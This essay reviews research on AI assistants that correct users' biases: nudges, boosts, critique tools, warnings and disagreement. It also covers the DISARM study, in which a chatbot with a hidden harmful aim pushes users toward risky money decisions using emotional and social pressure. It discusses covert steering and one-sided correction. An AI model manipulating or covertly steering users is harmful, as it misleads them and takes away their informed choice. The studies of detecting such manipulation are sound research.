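The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends correction without consent in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). A practice is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with how people gather or weigh information, does so without consulting them, and aims to make their beliefs more accurate. Courts do this when they keep a defendant's criminal record from a jury. They expect jurors to give the record too much weight, and they don't ask the jurors whether they could ignore it.

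The case for such interference is that many people accept that others are biased but make an exception for themselves, so a correction they have to request will miss many of those who need it. Ahlstrom-Vij defends interference only when there is good evidence that it will make the people affected better informed, and when this gain does not conflict with other moral or practical reasons.

The strongest objection to covert correction is that an assistant that doesn't consult people loses information it needs. A court can rely on evidence about jurors in general because it applies one rule to all of them. An assistant has to judge one person from a few remarks, and it may be wrong about half the time when it detects a bias. If it steers that person covertly, nobody can correct its mistakes. People's blindness to their own biases is therefore a good reason for an assistant to raise the subject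 unasked, but not for hiding what it is doing.

### Steering a choice or building a skill

*Nudging and Boosting* (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017) distinguishes two ways of improving decisions. A nudge steers people towards an option by changing how the choices appear, such as by listing the library first, while leaving all of them available. A boost builds a skill that people can use themselves, such as turning percentages into counts. Someone who asks how many of 1,000 passages are biased, and how many of the sound ones a detector would flag, can judge any detector's alarms.

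Removing an intervention helps to show whether it was a nudge or a boost. Behaviour should return to normal once a nudge is removed, whereas a successful boost leaves the person with the skill. By this test, the advice about sunk costs in the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) trial was not a boost, because people who had received it did no better on a new problem about a cinema ticket.

Critics object that nudges can work without the person understanding anything, so they serve whoever arranges the options. Defenders reply that some arrangement is unavoidable, since an assistant listing options has to mention one of them first. This is true, but the assistant could still explain why it chose that order.

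The weakness of boosts is that they require time, motivation and some ability. The people who most need a skill may be the least willing or able to learn it, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that nudges can work better in such cases. A volunteer who books one room a year might reasonably decide that a lesson on sunk costs is not worth the effort.

### An assistant that asks questions

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a design close to a boost in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020). Their assistant would ask people for their reasons, supply relevant facts, and point out vague concepts and faulty logic, but leave the conclusion to them. They contrast it with a system that works out what people ought to do from their values, which would give those who followed it little practice in moral reasoning.

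But questions can also steer a person's judgement. Asking "Which room would you choose if both had been free?" is a good way to expose a sunk cost, but it directs attention to the payment and away from the invitations. To avoid correcting only one side, the assistant would have to question the case for moving just as closely, for instance by asking what the club would do if the new room wasn't ready.

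According to earlier research reviewed in *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, while other users find ways around the restriction. BIT's reflective chatbot, which asked broad questions, did little to reduce the biases it was tested on.

### Criticising the user's own argument

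An assistant could ask more precise questions if it had a model of the person's argument. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) built such an assistant to help people predict whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Users first chose an answer, marked the features that supported it, and said how confident they were. The assistant then used a statistical model trained on past sales to check that argument for gaps.

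Suppose someone predicts a high price because the house has a large living area and a good kitchen. Given only those two features, the model might put the probability of a high price at 60 per cent. If adding the house's age lowers this to 45 per cent, the user has overlooked a reason against the prediction:

change = P(high price | area, kitchen, age) − P(high price | area, kitchen) = 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15

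The system pointed out any overlooked feature that changed the probability by more than 4 percentage points. It also looked for cited features that weakened the user's case, and for the best argument for a different price. For each problem, it first asked how the user's confidence would change. It then gave the model's estimate of that change and showed how often similar houses in the data had sold at that price. It never showed the model's prediction.

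Tian and colleagues compared this critique with a standard assistant that used the same model but recommended an answer and explained it. The full experiment, with 402 people, also had a group with no AI and a group that saw evidence for and against every possible answer.

| | Recommendation | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 67% | 54% |
| Failed to agree with the model when it was right | 20% | 28% |
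| Mental demand, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The critique reduced over-reliance, but people also missed more of the model's correct answers. The loss was larger than the gain because the model was right on 80 per cent of the tasks. Over ten houses, people who received the critique missed about 0.6 more correct answers and agreed with about 0.25 fewer wrong ones. At these rates, the critique could improve accuracy only if the model were wrong more than about 38 per cent of the time. The critique group was not significantly more accurate than people with no AI, but the groups that saw a recommendation or evidence for each answer were.

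Even the fall in over-reliance is hard to interpret. People who received the critique never saw the model's prediction, which may be the only reason they matched fewer of its mistakes. In that case, hiding the prediction would have been enough to reduce over-reliance. A comparison with the group that had no AI would have helped test this, but the reliance figures cover only the groups with AI.

The reduction in over-reliance was also clear only among people who knew more about property, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. The critique did not detectably improve anyone's unaided performance afterwards. Of the 102 people who compared it with a plain recommendation, 75 preferred the recommendation and 22 the critique. People who disliked the critique complained that it gave them too much information and made them doubt themselves more, while those who liked it said it made them think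 for themselves first. Some of the extra doubt may have been useful, since overconfidence is also a bias.

This method would be hard to use for the volunteer's decision because no dataset records how thousands of club meetings went in similar rooms. A language model can criticise an argument without such data, but Tian and colleagues find that existing systems that do this often give generic feedback.

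Lim (2025), in *DeBiasMe*, proposes a tool closer to a bias-correcting assistant. Before a student sends a prompt to a chatbot, the tool highlights possible biases in it, such as a question framed to confirm what the student already believes, and suggests other wording. After the chatbot replies, a diagram links possible biases to particular passages. Lim has tested early versions for usability but has not measured whether students reason better. She also warns that flagging people's biases can make them defensive. She suggests that the tool show a confidence level for each flag, which is sensible because bias detectors are often wrong.

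### Feedback on how people use the assistant

Another approach is to let people ask for full answers but tell them what they give up by doing so. Maier and colleagues tested this with 704 adults in the UK who practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without help. The assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only if someone asked.

After each practice problem, some people received a short message that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. It didn't tell them to ask for less help. Others earned more points for doing more of the work themselves. A correct answer earned 10 points if they reached it alone or with general guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the full answer. Another group received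 both the messages and the points.

| Condition | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

With the groups combined, people who received feedback got about 66 per cent of the test right, compared with 60 per cent for those who had AI without feedback. The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. As planned in advance, Maier and colleagues used one-sided statistical tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-sided tests, neither the fall in requests for answers nor the improvement in test scores would quite have reached statistical significance.

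The feedback groups did about as well as people who had never had AI, so feedback at most prevented a loss. That loss may have been small, because people with AI alone did not score significantly lower than people without it. This may be because the assistant gave answers only on request, and fewer than 40 per cent of the AI-only group ever asked for one. Requiring people to ask for answers might protect learning by itself, although the experiment had no version that gave answers automatically.

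The feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one too 70 per cent of the time without feedback and 56 per cent of the time with it. But the feedback did not make them measurably better at predicting their test scores or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

People who received the feedback also reported less mental effort than people who earned points. The points mostly discouraged people from using the assistant at all. Someone working on decisions rather than fractions might get similar feedback, such as a note that the assistant had chosen between the options in each of their last five conversations. Nobody has tested whether this would help people notice their own biases.

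### Planning before the assistant writes

People at work often want a finished document more than a lesson. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested whether some planning would improve such documents. They asked 297 people to write two briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day working week for city employees and one about hybrid work. For the first brief, about half of them used panels with questions about the reader, purpose and scope, followed by options for dividing up the task. The AI wrote a draft only after these steps. Everyone wrote the second brief without the panels.

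The panels improved the first brief by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4, as scored by a language model. The same people's second briefs scored 0.07 points higher than the control group's. Human raters who read a sample of 107 briefs found much larger differences, of about 0.44 and 0.43 points. However, they saw the original formatting, while the language model was given plain text. Briefs written with the panels had more headings, which may have impressed the human raters.

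| First brief | Standard chat | With planning panels |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 16 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Mental load, from 1 to 10 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Could name a topic they had written about, three days later | 46% | 65% |

People who used the panels also found the AI less helpful and felt less in control, even though the panels left more of the decisions to them. This is a problem for any assistant that leaves the judgement with its user, because people may stop using a design that helps them. Kewenig and colleagues call the extra effort "productive friction".

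The extra time doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement. On the second brief, both groups took about 11 minutes, but those who had used the panels earlier still did slightly better and gave the AI clearer instructions. The memory result is less certain because only 159 people returned for the follow-up. The researchers also did not publish their analysis plan in advance.

None of this shows that people reasoned with less bias. A clear goal and a well-organised brief can support a bad decision, and someone who has already decided to keep the hotel can plan an excellent memo defending it. To address bias, the panels would need to include questions about the decision itself, such as what evidence would change the writer's mind.

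### Warnings about mistakes

A warning takes much less effort than a planning session. Vicente and Matute tested different warnings in their experiments with an invented disease, in which an AI gave the wrong advice on one kind of tissue sample. In the first experiment, some students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80 per cent were correct. In the other two experiments, the warning was a general message that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

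| Errors on the samples the AI always got wrong | While the AI was on | After it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | about 14% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
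| Experiment 3: warning, but never had AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, telling people about the AI's errors helped more than presenting the same information as successes, though the two groups did not differ significantly. It also didn't make people reject the AI's correct advice. A short warning can therefore be useful, and it takes very little effort to add.

The third experiment is less encouraging. While the AI was on, people who had read the warning made almost as many errors as those who hadn't, and eight times as many as people working alone. After the AI was switched off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from people who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning reduced the lasting effect of the AI's bias. That is plausible, but the warned and unwarned groups also did not differ significantly after the AI was switched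 off.

Knowing that the AI made errors also wasn't enough. In the first experiment, people with no information about the AI's accuracy estimated that 22 per cent of its advice was wrong, close to the true 17 per cent, yet they still followed much of the bad advice. People need to know which recommendations to doubt, so an assistant's warning that it often misjudges sunk costs would be more useful than a general warning that it can make mistakes.

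### Showing people a disagreement

An assistant that disagrees with people gives them something specific to doubt. In *Biased AI improves human decision-making but reduces trust* (2025), Shiyang Lai, Junsol Kim and colleagues ran trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with versions of GPT-4o that had different political slants. People performed better and showed less bias with a partisan assistant than with a neutral one, especially when it opposed their own views. However, they trusted the partisan assistants less, underrating them and overrating the neutral ones. When people used two assistants, with slants on either side of their own position, their opinion of the help more closely matched how much it had improved their performance.

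This seems to contradict the experiments on writing, in which slanted suggestions shifted people's opinions. The difference may be that people evaluating a claim expect to accept or reject what they read, whereas writers are looking for their next sentence. An assistant that openly disagrees with people also gives them a reason to argue.

Even so, two slants don't necessarily cancel out. A user may trust whichever assistant agrees with them and dismiss the other, or may be persuaded by the better-argued side even if it is wrong. Whoever picks the two positions also decides what counts as the middle. On a question with a known answer, such as whether the £300 can be recovered, having an assistant argue each side would only make the answer look uncertain.

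A tool from Cornell University, presented in 2026 at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, helps people check their own consistency by showing them contradictions between the values they state and the choices they make. If the volunteer says that members' convenience matters most and then picks the room with worse parking, the tool could show the two answers side by side. The volunteer could then change the booking or decide that convenience matters less than they had said.

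Pointing out that a choice contradicts a person's stated values respects their judgement better than diagnosing a bias does, but it relies heavily on those stated values, and a short list leaves out a lot. Someone who says "convenience matters most" may mean "unless it upsets people who already have the address", in which case the apparent contradiction is a false alarm. Someone can also resolve a real contradiction in the wrong way, by changing a sound value to match a biased choice.

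### Labels on manipulative tactics

Some tools protect people from manipulation by the assistant rather than from their own biases. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface called DISARM, which exposes manipulation during a conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot may be manipulative. Small tags then mark replies that use emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking a tag highlights the phrase and shows the name of the tactic, how it may be influencing the reader, and the hidden aim it may serve.

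In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. People's belief in the claim the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it, a 78 per cent smaller rise. Their confidence in their beliefs rose by a similar amount in both groups, so the labels did not leave them generally unsure.

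The effect was stronger than in the shopping experiments, where a warning and "Sponsored" labels made little clear difference. DISARM may have worked better because it explained particular sentences and exposed a harmful motive rather than an ordinary commercial one. But the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed, because no group received only the opening warning.

A larger problem is that the labels came from the chatbot itself. It chose a tactic and an aim before each reply, and DISARM displayed that plan, which a real manipulator would not provide. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies, two of the researchers agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49), and a language model's labels barely agreed with theirs (between 0.01 and 0.11). The 78 per cent is therefore an estimate of what accurate labels could achieve, and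 nobody can yet produce such labels for an uncooperative chatbot.

Labels could wrongly flag an honest assistant for emotional pressure when it says the £300 is lost whichever room the club uses, and the volunteer might then ignore a good correction. The experiment did not include an honest chatbot, so it doesn't show how people respond to false alarms. DISARM users were right to rate the manipulative chatbot's intentions lower than people without the labels did (3.5 compared with 5.0 out of 7). Trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups, mostly by the time the researchers had explained the deception.

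People who knew about manipulation did not always challenge it. They offered no resistance in about 40 per cent of their messages. They confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5 per cent, less often than they disputed its arguments or asked for something more specific. People who more often went along with the chatbot tended to shift their beliefs more, but this doesn't show that arguing back protected anyone, since people who were already sceptical would have argued more.

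### What the rules cover

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI techniques that are subliminal or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The ban applies if a technique materially distorts people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

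DISARM's chatbot might meet these conditions if a company released it and its users lost their savings. An assistant that quietly steered the volunteer to the library would not meet them, because using the wrong meeting room is not significant harm. The ban would also be hard to apply to an assistant that pointed out only one side's mistakes. Each correction would be true, and each user might suffer little harm, even if the assistant influenced millions. If the slant had arisen by accident in training, it would also be harder to call the technique purposefully manipulative.

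Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency, understand the system's limits, and disregard or override its output. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education and the courts. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for most of these systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

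The awareness requirement would cover a system that advises employers on which applicants to reject, but not an ordinary chatbot that helps a volunteer choose a room. Even where the requirement applies, awareness may not be enough, since people in Vicente and Matute's third experiment followed bad advice despite a warning. Vicente and Matute also point out that the legislation does not define adequate human supervision or the skills it requires. A provider could meet the requirement without showing that people catch more of the system's mistakes.

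Company rules can cover everyday conversations that the law does not. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including human agency. Unlike the ban in the AI Act, this value does not depend on significant harm, so it gives a reason against covertly steering the volunteer even when the stakes are low. An earlier version, from 2025, told models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis or omission, a description that fits one-sided correction well.

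Agency has to be balanced against the other values, and the new Spec makes faithfulness to people's intentions the foundation. If the volunteer asks for help with an invitation to the hotel, the assistant could write it without comment, because an instruction is usually the clearest sign of what someone wants. It could also mention that the library is free, because the volunteer's wider aim is a good meeting. Both responses leave the decision with the volunteer, but only mentioning the library gives them a chance to notice a bias.

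The Spec applies only to OpenAI's models and describes what they should do, which may differ from what they actually do. It would not by itself reveal a slant that the developers didn't know about.
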